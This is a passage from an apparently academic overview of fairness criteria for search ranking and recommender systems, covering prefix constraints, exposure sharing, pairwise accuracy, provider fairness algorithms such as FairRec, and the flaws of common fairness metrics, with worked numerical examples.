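Testing more prefixes makes a fair process more likely to fail the test at least once. With the minimums above, it would fail somewhere in the first ten places 12.9% of the time rather than 10%. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the significance level. For a list of 100 with a target of one half, they use about 0.021, which relaxes the minimums to one protected candidate in the top 6 and two in the top 9.

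The allowance for chance makes sense for a single list but can hide a systematic shortfall across many. Under the uncorrected test, a website could put women in places 4, 7 and 9 of the top ten in every search. Each list would pass, although women would hold 30% of the places instead of 50% and get 23% of the exposure. Chance could not explain such a shortfall over a thousand searches.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a stricter rule that LinkedIn used in its search tool for recruiters. If a group's target share is p, the top k results must include at least p × k of its members, rounded down. With a target of one half, the top ten must include at least five members of the group, whereas FA\*IR's uncorrected test requires three. For each search, LinkedIn set the target to the group's share of the candidates who matched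 the recruiter's criteria.

The algorithm fills the list from the top, much as FA\*IR does, and always meets the minimums if there are no more than three groups and enough candidates in each. With four or more groups, it can fail to meet them because several groups need the same position in the list.

In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn showed the re-ranked results to a random half of its recruiter users. Results were representative in 95% of searches by this half and 33% of searches by the other half. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users.

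The 95% figure shows that the algorithm did what LinkedIn designed it to do, but the message counts combine men and women, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted more women.

Organisations are sometimes unsure how to score candidates. An employer choosing staff for promotion, for example, may not know how much weight to give productivity and leadership. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, simulate rankings under many possible weightings and give the fairer ones more influence on the final result. In their experiments, this improved the representation of protected groups in the favourable positions. The approach is attractive when several weightings are equally defensible, but it offers little help to an employer with good reasons for the weights it already uses.

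### Sharing out exposure

Singh and Joachims consider three ways of sharing exposure between groups. The first is to give each group the same average exposure. No single ranking of the six job seekers can do this, because the group with the top place always gets more exposure. Even if the men take places 1, 5 and 6, their exposures add up to 1.74, against 1.56 for the women.

The website can solve this by alternating men and women in the list and choosing at random, with equal probability, whether the best man or the best woman comes first. Both groups then have an average exposure of 0.55. The list's usefulness to employers, measured as relevance times exposure, falls by only 0.4%.

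For longer lists, Singh and Joachims use linear programming to find the best probability of each candidate appearing in each place, then convert these probabilities into a lottery over complete rankings. The website can keep each user's draw fixed, so repeating a search does not reshuffle the results.

Equal exposure reduces usefulness much more when the groups differ greatly in relevance. If the men scored 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same lottery would be the best available, but usefulness would fall by 21%.

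The second option makes average exposure proportional to average relevance. In the original example, the men would get an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54. This is Thorndike's rule from 1971, with exposure in place of selection and relevance in place of success. Singh and Joachims call it a "disparate treatment" constraint, although that term means something different in discrimination law.

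Sometimes no ranking can satisfy the proportional rule. With three men and three women, one group's average exposure can be at most 1.8 times the other's. If the men are 40 times as relevant, the women get more than a proportional share even in the bottom three places. Adding candidates who belong to neither group can make a solution possible because it creates lower places.

The third option makes clicks proportional to relevance, assuming that the chance of a click is exposure times relevance. It can amount to the first option, though it sounds stricter than the second. If everyone within each group is equally relevant, clicks divided by relevance equals exposure, so the groups must have equal average exposure.

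All three options compare group averages, so they allow large gaps within a group. In the lottery that equalizes exposure, the most relevant man gets an exposure of 0.82 and the third most relevant man gets 0.37, although their relevance differs by only 0.02.

### Many searches instead of one

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) applies the proportional rule to individuals over a series of rankings. Each person's total attention should be proportional to their total relevance. If employers look only at the first result, then over 1,000 searches the strongest of the six job seekers should come first 172 times and the weakest 161 times.

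Biega and colleagues' method keeps running totals of the attention each person has received and the attention they deserved. For each new search, it reorders the results to narrow the gap between the two while keeping ranking quality above a set minimum. They tested it on Airbnb listings, using guest ratings as the measure of relevance and simulating attention. When they sorted 1,728 listings in Geneva by rating and assumed that only the first got any attention, unfairness grew with every search. With no quality minimum, reordering brought unfairness close to zero about once every 1,728 searches, after the listings had taken turns at the top. A host late in the rotation might wait a long time for a booking. Stricter quality minimums left more unfairness.

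Proportionality also requires a relevance score on which zero means no relevance, and star ratings have no such zero. A top-rated listing should get 25% more attention than one rated a star lower if the site numbers its ratings from 1 to 5, but 33% more if it numbers the same ratings from 0 to 4.

Another problem with adding up attention across different searches is that a website could compensate a plumber for low positions in searches for plumbers by showing that plumber to people who want an electrician. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, therefore propose that items with the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure within each query. A fixed ranking fails whenever two items share a grade, but a system can pass by shuffling items within each grade every time someone searches. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair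 Ranking Track* (2021) describes a competition that used this approach, in which each search system submitted several rankings per query.

The result depends on how finely assessors grade relevance. If they grade all six job seekers "suitable", each should get an expected exposure of 0.55. If every difference of 0.01 counts as a separate grade, sorting by relevance satisfies the criterion and the exposure gap of 0.32 between men and women remains.

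### Comparing pairs of items

In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) measure how often a system ranks an item the user wants above one the user does not want, rather than estimating exposure. They call this pairwise accuracy and require it to be equal across groups of items when the items compared received the same level of engagement after being clicked.

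Overall pairwise accuracy can hide a bias between groups. Suppose a system ranks three items from group A and three from group B for two users:

- The first user clicks A1, and the order was A2, A3, B1, **A1**, B2, B3.
- The second user clicks B1, and the order was A1, A2, A3, **B1**, B2, B3.

In each case the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from group B, while B1 ranks below everything from group A. Beutel and colleagues therefore also calculate accuracy separately for pairs from different groups and pairs from the same group.

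They tested this on a large recommender system in live use, comparing a sensitive subgroup of about 0.2% of items with the rest. To avoid position bias, the system showed some users two randomly chosen relevant items in second and third place, in random order, and recorded which one they clicked. When the two items came from different groups, the model was 35.6% more accurate if the clicked item was outside the subgroup. Penalizing this difference during training reduced it to 2.6%, partly by making the model less accurate for items outside the subgroup. In most live tests, overall user engagement did not change.

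The penalty does not require the system to know an item's group when it makes a recommendation. This is useful because Beutel and colleagues knew the group of only a small share of items. Re-ranking methods like LinkedIn's need to know every candidate's group.

Calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness. If users click 30% of the items from group A and 20% of those from group B, a model that predicts its group's average click rate for every item is calibrated within groups. But it ranks every item from group A above every item from group B, even for users who want something from group B. In the live system, the original model ranked the subgroup's items first about as often as users preferred them, while the corrected model ranked them first more often than that.

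### Counterparts in classification

| Ranking criterion | Closest criterion in classification |
|---|---|
| Share of each prefix matches share of all candidates | Demographic parity at every threshold |
| Share of each prefix matches share of qualified candidates | Equal opportunity at every threshold |
| Equal average exposure | Demographic parity |
| Average exposure proportional to average relevance | Thorndike's rule |
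| Equity of attention | Individual fairness |
| Equal expected exposure within each relevance grade | Separation |
| Equal pairwise accuracy | Equal opportunity |

These ranking criteria do not match their classification counterparts exactly. FA\*IR, for example, sets only a minimum for one group and allows for chance variation. LinkedIn's rule corresponds to equal opportunity only if everyone who matches a recruiter's search is qualified and nobody else is. A recruiter who searches for ten years of unbroken experience will exclude many mothers before the rule applies.

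Fairness criteria for ranking conflict in much the same way as those for classification. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are suitable for a job, and a website gives every suitable candidate an exposure of 0.6 and everyone else 0.3. Equally suitable candidates then get the same exposure whichever group they belong to, but average exposure is 0.48 in group A and 0.39 in group B.

### Relevance, attention and opportunity

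Most exposure criteria rely on relevance scores, which may be biased. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) notes that researchers often use relevance as a proxy for worthiness without defining worthiness. In the job-seeker example, the whole 0.03 difference in relevance between men and women could come from 3% of employers who reject every woman. Proportional exposure would then shrink the exposure gap from 0.32 to 0.02, a large improvement, but men would still get more exposure because some employers are prejudiced. Singh and Joachims mention the possibility of such bias but do not try to correct for it.

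Prefix constraints depend less on the scores because the target can come from a law or a voluntary commitment. Spain, for example, requires women to make up at least 40% of candidates in many elections. But an algorithm like FA\*IR still uses the scores to decide which women to move up.

It is also uncertain how much attention each position in a ranking gets. The logarithmic formula is a convention, and Biega and colleagues tested a different model, in which each place gets half the attention of the one above. Under that model, the three men at the top of the job-seeker list get 8 times as much exposure as the women, compared with 1.8 times under the logarithmic formula. A website can estimate attention from its own click data, but people's behaviour may also depend on what they have already seen. Diaz and colleagues include a model in which a searcher who finds something relevant may stop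 looking, so an item's exposure depends on how relevant the items above it are.

The lottery that alternates men and women avoids part of this problem. Each position goes to a man half the time and a woman half the time, so the two groups get equal exposure under any model in which attention depends only on position. The probabilities needed for proportional exposure, however, change with the model.

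Finally, exposure helps the people being ranked only if users act on it. A recruiter who sees more women in the results can still contact only the men. Singh and Joachims' click model does not account for this bias, since it assumes that everyone who examines a result judges it by its relevance.

### When the measures disagree

In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) rewrote several competing fairness measures in a common notation and compared them on search and recommendation data. They noted that practitioners had little guidance on which one to use.

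A ranking of just six people can be fair by one criterion and unfair by another. Suppose three women and three men are equally qualified, and a website always ranks them in the order woman, man, man, man, woman, woman.

| Measure | Women | Men | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | 0.58 | 0.52 | Women |
| Places in the top 4 | 1 | 3 | Men |
| Woman–man pairs in which this group ranks higher | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | Men |

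With a target of half women, this ranking passes FA\*IR's uncorrected test but fails LinkedIn's rule, which requires two women in the top four. The best measure depends on how people use the list. If an employer always interviews the first four, the number of women among them matters more than average exposure.

Some measures are also undefined in extreme cases. LinkedIn's "skew" is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top results to its target share. If the group is absent from the top results, the ratio is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the measure fails when underrepresentation is most severe. A developer can add a small number to avoid this, but the choice of number then determines how severe the underrepresentation appears.

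LinkedIn also used a measure called NDKL, which combines the differences between actual and target shares over the whole list, giving more weight to the top. If the target is one half, NDKL gives the same score for a given shortfall of women as for an equal shortfall of men. When there are two groups, it also cannot reach its ideal value of zero, because the top-ranked candidate belongs to only one of them.

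### Beyond average attention

Two people can get the same attention on average but face different risks of getting little. Suppose one worker is certain to appear first in one of two searches, and another has a 50% chance of appearing first in each. Both come first once on average, but the second has a 25% chance of never coming first. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, therefore compare the whole distribution of a person's attention over time with a distribution based on their relevance. They measure unfairness as the largest difference between the two for any individual. They prove that, for a class of difference measures, group unfairness can't exceed this figure, so a system that treats every individual nearly fairly also treats groups nearly fairly.

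Balagopalan and colleagues also object that earlier criteria treat all attention as good. If one of two equally relevant builders comes first in searches for "reliable builders" and the other in searches for "builders with complaints", equity of attention would count this as fair. The researchers call this fairwashing, because the ranking looks fairer than it is, and they adjust the measures to account for whether a query is positive or negative. That requires someone to classify the queries, which is easy for these two but much harder for a search on a person's name.

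### Auditing candidate-ranking software

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, and an outside auditor can rarely see how such software calculates its scores. Ferrara describes a test called CONDOR that needs only the candidates' features, their sensitive attributes and the final ranking. It checks whether the ranking still depends on a sensitive attribute after accounting for the features. As with conditional demographic parity, passing the test is reassuring only to the extent that those features are legitimate grounds for ranking candidates.

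An auditor who can run the software can instead change a candidate's details and see how the results change. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write 100 neutral résumés. They also created versions that signalled characteristics such as sex, age or disability but kept the qualifications the same. A ranking model then scored how closely each résumé matched a job description. The model was a stand-in for commercial software, so the results do not show whether any product on the market is biased.

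Changes in scores, places on the shortlist and error rates stayed within the researchers' limits, but the average change in rank and a measure of ranking quality were borderline. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that auditors should use several kinds of measure.

One of the borderline results was for the neutral baseline, which carried no demographic signal, so demographic bias cannot have caused it. A candidate's rank depends on everyone else in the list. If 20 candidates have almost identical scores, a tiny change in one score can move that candidate past all the others, while the same change may have no effect where scores are further apart. An auditor should therefore check how far candidates move after a neutral edit, such as a reworded sentence, before treating a change in rank as evidence of discrimination.

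## Fairness in recommendation

A recommender system gives each user a different list, which makes equal treatment harder to define than in search, where everyone who types the same query can be shown the same ranking. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) imagines a job site that wants equally qualified men and women to see jobs with similar salaries. If men click more optimistically on highly paid jobs, a system that learns from clicks will show men more of those jobs. The site cannot fix this by showing everyone the best jobs, because people disagree about which jobs are best, and some would accept lower pay for flexible hours or a shorter commute. The site has to choose salary as the outcome to control and accept that some lists will match users' behaviour less closely.

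Burke divides the parties with a stake in a recommender system into the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers of the items, and the platform. A bank that recommends its own credit cards needs to consider fairness only to consumers, since it is the sole provider. On Kiva, where people fund interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs, the users are in effect donors, so fairness matters for the partners who submit loan requests. A rental site may have to protect both minority tenants and minority landlords.

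The platform usually wants revenue, but it also needs both sides to stay. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023) calls the revenue a platform gives up to protect users and items the "price of fairness". This price can be high if the platform's goals differ greatly from those of the two sides.

### Errors in predicted ratings

Fairness to users usually means that the system serves them equally well, whether the comparison is between groups or between individuals. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, compare the errors in a system's predicted ratings between two groups, such as women and men. For each item, let w be the average predicted rating minus the average true rating among women, and let m be the same for men. Each of their measures is an average over all items:

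- value unfairness: |w − m|
- absolute unfairness: | |w| − |m| |
- underestimation unfairness: |max(0, −w) − max(0, −m)|
- overestimation unfairness: |max(0, w) − max(0, m)|

Suppose a university's system recommends courses. For physics, its predictions are 0.5 points too low for women and 0.5 too high for men. For drawing, they are 1 point too high for women and 0.2 too high for men.

| Unfairness | Physics | Drawing | Average |
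|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Absolute | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Underestimation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overestimation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Absolute unfairness is zero for physics because the errors are the same size for women and men, although the system steers women away from the course and men towards it. Underestimation matters most when missing a recommendation would seriously disadvantage the user, for example if a student never hears about a subject she would excel in. Overestimation matters more when users spend a lot of time checking each suggestion.

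In these formulas, value unfairness is always the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, which helps explain why Yao and Huang could reduce both by training a model to reduce value unfairness. Their published figures add up only roughly, so their code may differ slightly from the formulas. The formulas also rule out high absolute unfairness alongside low value unfairness, which Yao and Huang suggest can occur when one group's errors are large in both directions. Errors are averaged within each group first, so if predictions are 2 points too high for half the women and 2 points too low for the other half, the women's error counts as zero in all four measures.

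Yao and Huang reject demographic parity, which would require equal average predictions for women and men, because tastes differ. In their film data, women rated musicals 3.79 out of 5 on average, and men rated them 3.58.

They also show that accurate ratings can produce unfair predictions. In a simulation with 400 students and 300 courses, every rating reflected the student's true preference. Unfairness still rose when few of the women in the data enjoyed science, and when women had rated fewer science courses than men. It was worst when both were true. Penalizing value unfairness during training cut it from 0.65 to 0.25 and made the predictions more accurate. On real data, with 2,953 people's ratings of 1,006 films, the same penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, with no significant change in accuracy.

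### Three ways to share exposure

For providers, the main concern is exposure. Researchers have proposed giving every provider equal exposure, allocating exposure in proportion to merit, or prioritizing the worst-off provider. Suppose a music service has 100 equally visible recommendations to divide between a large label and an independent musician. Listeners play 60% of the label's recommended songs and 20% of the musician's. In the table, merit is this play rate, and the worst-off provider is the one with the fewest plays.

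| Principle | Recommendations: label, musician | Plays: label, musician | Total plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 50, 50 | 30, 10 | 40 |
| Proportional to merit | 75, 25 | 45, 5 | 50 |
| Priority for the worst off | 25, 75 | 15, 15 | 30 |

The service would get the most plays, 60, by recommending only the label.

If the "worst off" provider is the one with the least exposure rather than the fewest plays, priority for the worst off also leads to a 50–50 split, unless something limits how much exposure one provider can get. Suppose the musician's songs suit only 30 of the 100 places. Equal exposure would then limit the label to 30 places as well and leave 40 empty, while priority for the worst off would give the musician 30 and the label 70.

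The result also depends on whether the service counts providers or items, a distinction that *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) draws. If the label has 90 songs and the musician has 10, equal exposure for every song gives the label 90 places.

Burke proposes a different mechanism, because providers cannot seek out recommendations and have to wait for a suitable user to arrive. Each provider would get a budget of artificial currency to bid for places in users' lists, with half the currency going to providers in a protected group and half to the other providers. If 10 of 100 employers on a job site are minority-owned, each of them gets nine times as much currency as each of the others. The two groups then have equal purchasing power, but an employer outside the protected group might reasonably object.

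### Popularity bias

Merit is hard to measure because a provider's record depends partly on how often the system recommended it before. Popularity bias is the tendency of recommender systems to concentrate exposure on items that are already popular. In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) simulated ordinary lists of 20 recommendations using data from Google's local business listings and the music site Last.fm. With a standard learned model, the least exposed half of businesses in and around Manhattan got 5% of all exposure, and the least exposed half of artists got 11%. Scoring businesses by their average rating divided by their distance from the user instead gave the least exposed half 32%. The choice of scoring rule can therefore greatly change how exposure is distributed, even without a fairness method.

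Recommender systems are also trained on data that their own recommendations produce. Suppose 40% of listeners would like each of two new songs, but by chance three of the first five listeners like song A and only one of the first five likes song B. A system that recommends the song with the better record will choose A. As more people hear A, its estimated appeal falls from 60% to about 40%, still above B's 20%. The system therefore stops recommending B and gets no new data to correct its estimate. Yao and Huang describe the same feedback loop for users. If a system rarely recommends science courses to women, it collects little data on which women would enjoy them.

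A service can weaken the loop by recommending a few items at random, much as a lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. Patro and colleagues argue that platforms have a commercial reason to act, since providers with little exposure may leave, giving users less choice. However, their simulation covers only one round of recommendations, so it shows how concentrated exposure is but not how that concentration grows.

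Popularity bias can also differ between a bundle and the items in it. *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation* (Nguyen, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that recommend book lists, playlists and outfits, and found notably different patterns of exposure for bundles and their items. A music service that shares exposure fairly among playlists should therefore check artists' exposure separately.

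### Protecting users and providers together

The simplest way to even out exposure is to recommend the items that have had the least so far, but Patro and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the quality of users' lists and harmed some users much more than others. Their algorithm, FairRec, guarantees most providers a minimum level of exposure, which they compare to a minimum wage, and spreads the loss of quality among users.

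The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set a minimum number of recommendations for each item and create that many copies of it.
2. Let users take turns. Each gets the available item that the system predicts they would like most, with no repeats.
3. When the copies run out, fill the remaining places with each user's favourites among the items not yet on their list, with no limit on copies.

Suppose four listeners have identical tastes and value artists P, Q, R and S at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Each listener gets two recommendations. Ordinary lists would give everyone P and Q, so R and S would get nothing. With a minimum of one recommendation per artist, FairRec gives these lists:

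| Listener | Taking turns | Filling up | Value compared with the best list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | 100% |
| 2 | Q | P | 100% |
| 3 | R | P | 82% |
| 4 | S | P | 76% |

Listener 4 would prefer listener 1's list, but not if either artist were removed from it. Patro and colleagues prove that FairRec always satisfies this condition, called envy-freeness up to one item. The guarantee is weak for short lists, because one item is half of a two-item list, and if each listener gets only one recommendation, the condition holds whatever the system does. The order of turns is also arbitrary. If the service used the same order every week, listener 4 would always get the worst list, so the service should vary the order.

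The highest minimum exposure that a platform can guarantee every item is the total number of recommendation places divided by the number of items, rounded down. With n items and k places per list, FairRec guarantees this minimum to at least n − k items and gives every item some exposure. For the 11,172 users and 855 businesses in the Google data, with 20 recommendations per user, the minimum is 261. Meeting it for every business would use 223,155 of the 223,440 places and make exposure almost equal, which Patro and colleagues consider potentially too harsh.

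In experiments, FairRec's lists were almost as good for users as ordinary ones. Raising the minimum exposure for providers reduced the exposure of very popular ones and lowered the average quality of users' lists. But the researchers measured quality with the same predicted scores that the algorithm used to choose items, so the experiments do not show whether real users would notice a difference. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) adds a step that swaps items between users to improve their lists while keeping the same guarantees.

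### Equal groups, unequal individuals

A recommender can serve groups equally well on average and still serve individuals very unequally. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found this in *Stairway to Fairness*, which compared group and individual measures of fairness to users on data about films, jobs and music. They tested four language models as recommenders, each with two kinds of prompt. They report similar results for two conventional recommenders but do not give the figures. A later section covers whether language models' recommendations change when users state their identity.

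They scored each user's top ten recommendations from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant items near the top. They measured inequality in these scores with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same score and approaches 1 if only one person has a score above 0. For the model GLM-4-9B on the film data, the Gini index was 0.13 between groups defined by sex, age and whether people worked, and 0.71 between individuals.

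The gap arises because group averages hide the differences within each group. Suppose two groups each have ten users, six who score 0 and four who score 0.6. Both groups average 0.24, so the Gini index is 0 between groups but 0.6 between individuals.

The film dataset was close to this case. Only 38% of users had any relevant film in their top ten, so the other 62% scored zero. Even if the 38% had all scored the same, the individual Gini index would have been 0.62. The other datasets show the same pattern.

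| Data | Users with no relevant item | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 34% | 0.46 |
| Films | 62% | 0.71 |
| Jobs | 95% | 0.96 |

The individual figure therefore depends heavily on how often the system fails altogether. It also partly reflects incomplete data, since a list of good films scores zero if the user happened not to rate any of them in the test period. A high individual Gini index is a good reason to improve the recommendations, but it does not by itself show that the system treats anyone unfairly.

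The group figure is limited by the small size of some groups. The 620 users were divided into 12 groups, the smallest of which had two people. For jobs, 523 users were divided into 36 groups with a median size of seven, so some of the differences between groups were probably noise. Rampisela and colleagues found that no measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the models in the same order as any measure of group fairness, and they recommend reporting both.

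Individual measures like the Gini index also compare everyone with everyone else, whereas individual fairness requires similar treatment only for similar people. Rampisela's thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found only one existing measure for users that considered similarity, and it compared the items in their lists, not how useful the lists were. But two similar people can get different lists that are equally good, or the same list when it suits only one of them. The thesis proposes multiplying the difference in recommendation quality between each pair of users by their similarity, then averaging over all pairs. A difference of 0.5 would count as 0.45 for two users with a similarity of 0.9, but only 0.05 if their similarity were 0.1.

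### Scores that a system cannot reach

Measures of fairness to items have more basic faults. The thesis examined eight that use only exposure, and found that many could not reach their stated best or worst score. Jain's index, for example, is meant to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the fairest. If a system gives each of m users k recommendations from n items, and item i appears cᵢ times, the index is

(km)² ÷ (n × Σcᵢ²).

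If 20 users each get 10 recommendations, there are only 200 places for 1,000 items. The fairest possible system recommends 200 different items once each and scores 200² ÷ (1,000 × 200), or 0.2. Someone who knew only the official range would think this system very unfair. The worst possible system recommends the same ten items to everyone and scores 0.01 rather than 0.

Other measures have different faults:

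- Entropy, a common measure of how evenly a system spreads exposure, is undefined if any item gets no recommendations, because its formula then takes the logarithm of zero.
- "Qualification fairness" counts only whether an item appears at all, so one recommendation is as good as a thousand.
- A measure that compares similar items can change when a developer represents the same items differently.
- The share of items that reach a guaranteed minimum, which Patro and colleagues used, can be perfect whatever the system recommends.

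The Last.fm data used in the FairRec experiments have 1,892 users and 17,632 artists. With nine recommendations per user, there are fewer places than artists, so the guaranteed minimum number of recommendations per artist rounds down to zero. Every artist then counts as satisfied, including those the system never recommends.

The thesis resolves several of these problems by redefining the undefined cases and by rescaling scores so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best results a system could achieve. Rescaling also helps with measures that combine exposure and relevance, some of which gave nearly perfect scores even to the most unfair recommendations possible. Without rescaling, a developer cannot tell from such a score whether a system is fair, and because the scores fall within a narrow range, two systems can look about equally fair when they are not.

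### When the ranking of methods reverses

Even a well-behaved measure has to weigh a provider with almost no exposure against one with far too much. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, use the generalized entropy index, which economists developed to measure inequality, because it makes this choice explicit. Let s be a provider's exposure divided by the average for all M providers. The index is

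GEI(α) = Σ(s^α − 1) ÷ (M × α × (α − 1)).

The general formula would divide by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so these values have separate formulas. At α = 0, the index is the average of −ln(s). A score of 0 means that all providers have equal exposure. Raising α shifts weight from providers with very little exposure to those with a lot.

Suppose two methods each share 400 recommendations among four providers.

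| | Exposure | GEI(0) | GEI(1) | GEI(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10, 130, 130, 130 | 0.379 | 0.198 | 0.135 |
| Method B | 60, 60, 60, 220 | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.240 |

Method B is fairer at α = 0 because A leaves one provider with almost nothing, but A is fairer at α = 2 because B lets one provider dominate. At α = 1 they are almost equally fair. Only scores in the same column are comparable, because the scale changes with α.

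The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every provider had its group's average exposure. Suppose method B's first two providers are small firms, with 60 recommendations each, and the other two are large, with 60 and 220. The group averages are 60 and 140. At α = 2, the between-group part is 0.08 and the within-group part is 0.16, so most of the inequality comes from the gap between the two large firms. The split depends on the grouping. If the provider with 220 were in a group of its own, all of the inequality would be between groups.

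Li and colleagues tested eight fairness methods, including FairRec, with two underlying recommenders on data about video games from Amazon, computer games from Steam and beers from BeerAdvocate. They estimated exposure with the logarithmic formula common in ranking and averaged it over each provider's items. To make the methods comparable, they tuned each one to keep about 90% of the original recommender's accuracy.

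Some methods were fairest at every value of α, but the ranking of others changed with α. On the beer data with one of the recommenders, FairRec was fairest at α = 0 and 0.5, while a method called ElasticRank was fairest at α = 1 and 2. Two conventional measures also gave different results, with FairRec fairer by the Gini index and ElasticRank fairer by entropy. A platform worried about breweries that nobody sees would choose FairRec, while one worried about a few breweries getting most of the exposure would choose ElasticRank. In repeated runs on the Steam data, most reversals were consistent, although one appeared in only 20% of runs.

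Results at α = 0 need care because the index uses the logarithm of each provider's exposure, which is undefined for a provider with none. Li and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount to every provider's exposure, and the size of that amount can determine the result. One recommender gave no exposure to 23 of the 42 Steam providers. Its GEI(0) was 15.4 when the researchers added a trillionth of the average exposure, and 7.9 when they added a millionth. With the smaller amount, each unexposed provider adds about 0.66 to the index, so nearly all of the 15.4 depends on an arbitrary constant. Changing the constant also reversed the order of two fairness methods, one of which gave exposure to every provider while the other missed two. When some providers have no exposure, the number of such providers is more informative than the index.

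Li and colleagues also merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one artificial provider. In the beer data, this combined 614 breweries, almost half of the total. They acknowledge that merging may hide inequality among small providers and change which method looks fairest. A platform that wants to protect small breweries would need to repeat the comparison without merging them.

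## How the surveys organise the criteria

Some surveys of fairness criteria list the definitions, others trace where bias comes from or sort the methods for reducing it, and a few are meant to help practitioners choose a criterion.

### Twenty definitions and one model

*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) collects 20 definitions of fairness and checks one logistic regression model against most of them. The model predicts good or bad credit from the German Credit dataset, with sex among its inputs. The dataset has no single women, so the paper compares married and divorced men with married and divorced women.

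| Measure | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 81% | 75% | Fail |
| Selection rate, given credit history, age and other factors | 46% | 49% | Pass |
| True positive rate | 86% | 86% | Pass |
| False positive rate | 70% | 55% | Fail |
| Precision | 73% | 74% | Pass |
| Accuracy | 68% | 71% | Pass |

The model met six definitions, failed eight and partly met two. Verma and Rubin did not test the other four, which need a causal model. German Credit does not record sex reliably, so these figures illustrate the definitions but are poor evidence about real lending.

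Some verdicts depend on how large a gap counts as unfair. Verma and Rubin treated gaps of 3 percentage points as minor and a gap of 6 points as a failure, without setting a limit in advance. The ratio of selection rates is 0.93, so the model that failed demographic parity would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

Whether a classifier counts as individually fair depends on the metric used. When Verma and Rubin switched each applicant's recorded sex, the prediction changed for 8.8% of applicants. They then measured similarity by age, dividing the difference between two applicants' ages by the 56-year range in the data. No cases violated the fairness condition when the ages differed by 5 years, but 6.7% did when they differed by 25.

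They also retrained the model without sex, switched the field again and found that no prediction changed. A model that never sees the sex field gives the same answer whatever the field contains, so this result does not support their inference that no other field was acting as a proxy. A lender that approves everyone north of the river and refuses everyone south of it would pass the same test.

### Three conditions behind most of the names

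The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan organises the group criteria under independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence compares whole groups, separation compares members of each group with the same true outcome, and sufficiency compares members with the same score or decision. Eleven of Verma and Rubin's 13 statistical definitions are versions of these conditions, some weaker and some stronger. The exceptions are equal accuracy and "treatment equality", which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives. The scheme does not cover individual or causal criteria.

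The scheme extends to ranking and recommendation if exposure or a predicted rating replaces the decision. For example, Zehlike and colleagues describe work by Kamishima and colleagues on recommenders whose predicted ratings have the same distribution for every value of the sensitive attribute, which is a form of independence. The table gives the nearest counterparts in each task.

| | Classification | Ranking | Recommendation |
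|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Equal selection rates | Equal average exposure, or proportional shares of the top places | Same distribution of predicted ratings in each group |
| Separation | Equal true and false positive rates | Equal exposure for groups within each relevance grade | Same distribution of predicted ratings among cases with the same true rating |
| Sufficiency | Same outcome rate at the same score | Same true relevance at the same predicted relevance | Same true rating at the same predicted rating |
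| Proportion to merit | Thorndike's rule | Exposure proportional to relevance | Exposure proportional to a provider's merit |
| Equal accuracy | Same share of correct decisions | Equally good results for groups of searchers | Equally good lists for groups of users |
| Individual fairness | Similar chances for similar people | Similar exposure for similarly relevant items | Equally good lists for similar users |
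| Counterfactual fairness | Same prediction had the person's group been different | Same score had the candidate's group been different | Same list had the user's group been different |

Some entries, such as those for sufficiency outside classification, translate the original criterion directly. A translation can leave out something important, because a recommender may satisfy a criterion for users but fail it for providers. Zehlike and colleagues refer readers to a survey in which Ekstrand and colleagues work out which ideas from classification carry over to search and recommendation.

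Most surveys separate group criteria from individual ones but differ in what else they include. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, adds subgroup fairness, which is meant to combine the strengths of both. *Fairness in Recommendation* adds a "hybrid" category for systems that must meet several requirements at once. Mehrabi and colleagues list counterfactual fairness as an individual criterion, while Verma and Rubin put it with the causal ones. Both classifications are accurate, since it uses a causal model to test how one person is treated.

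### One name for several criteria

Many criteria have several names. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) list four alternatives for demographic parity and three for equalized odds, including "disparate mistreatment" and "error rate balance". A reader can keep a list of synonyms, but it is harder to notice when two authors use the same name for different things.

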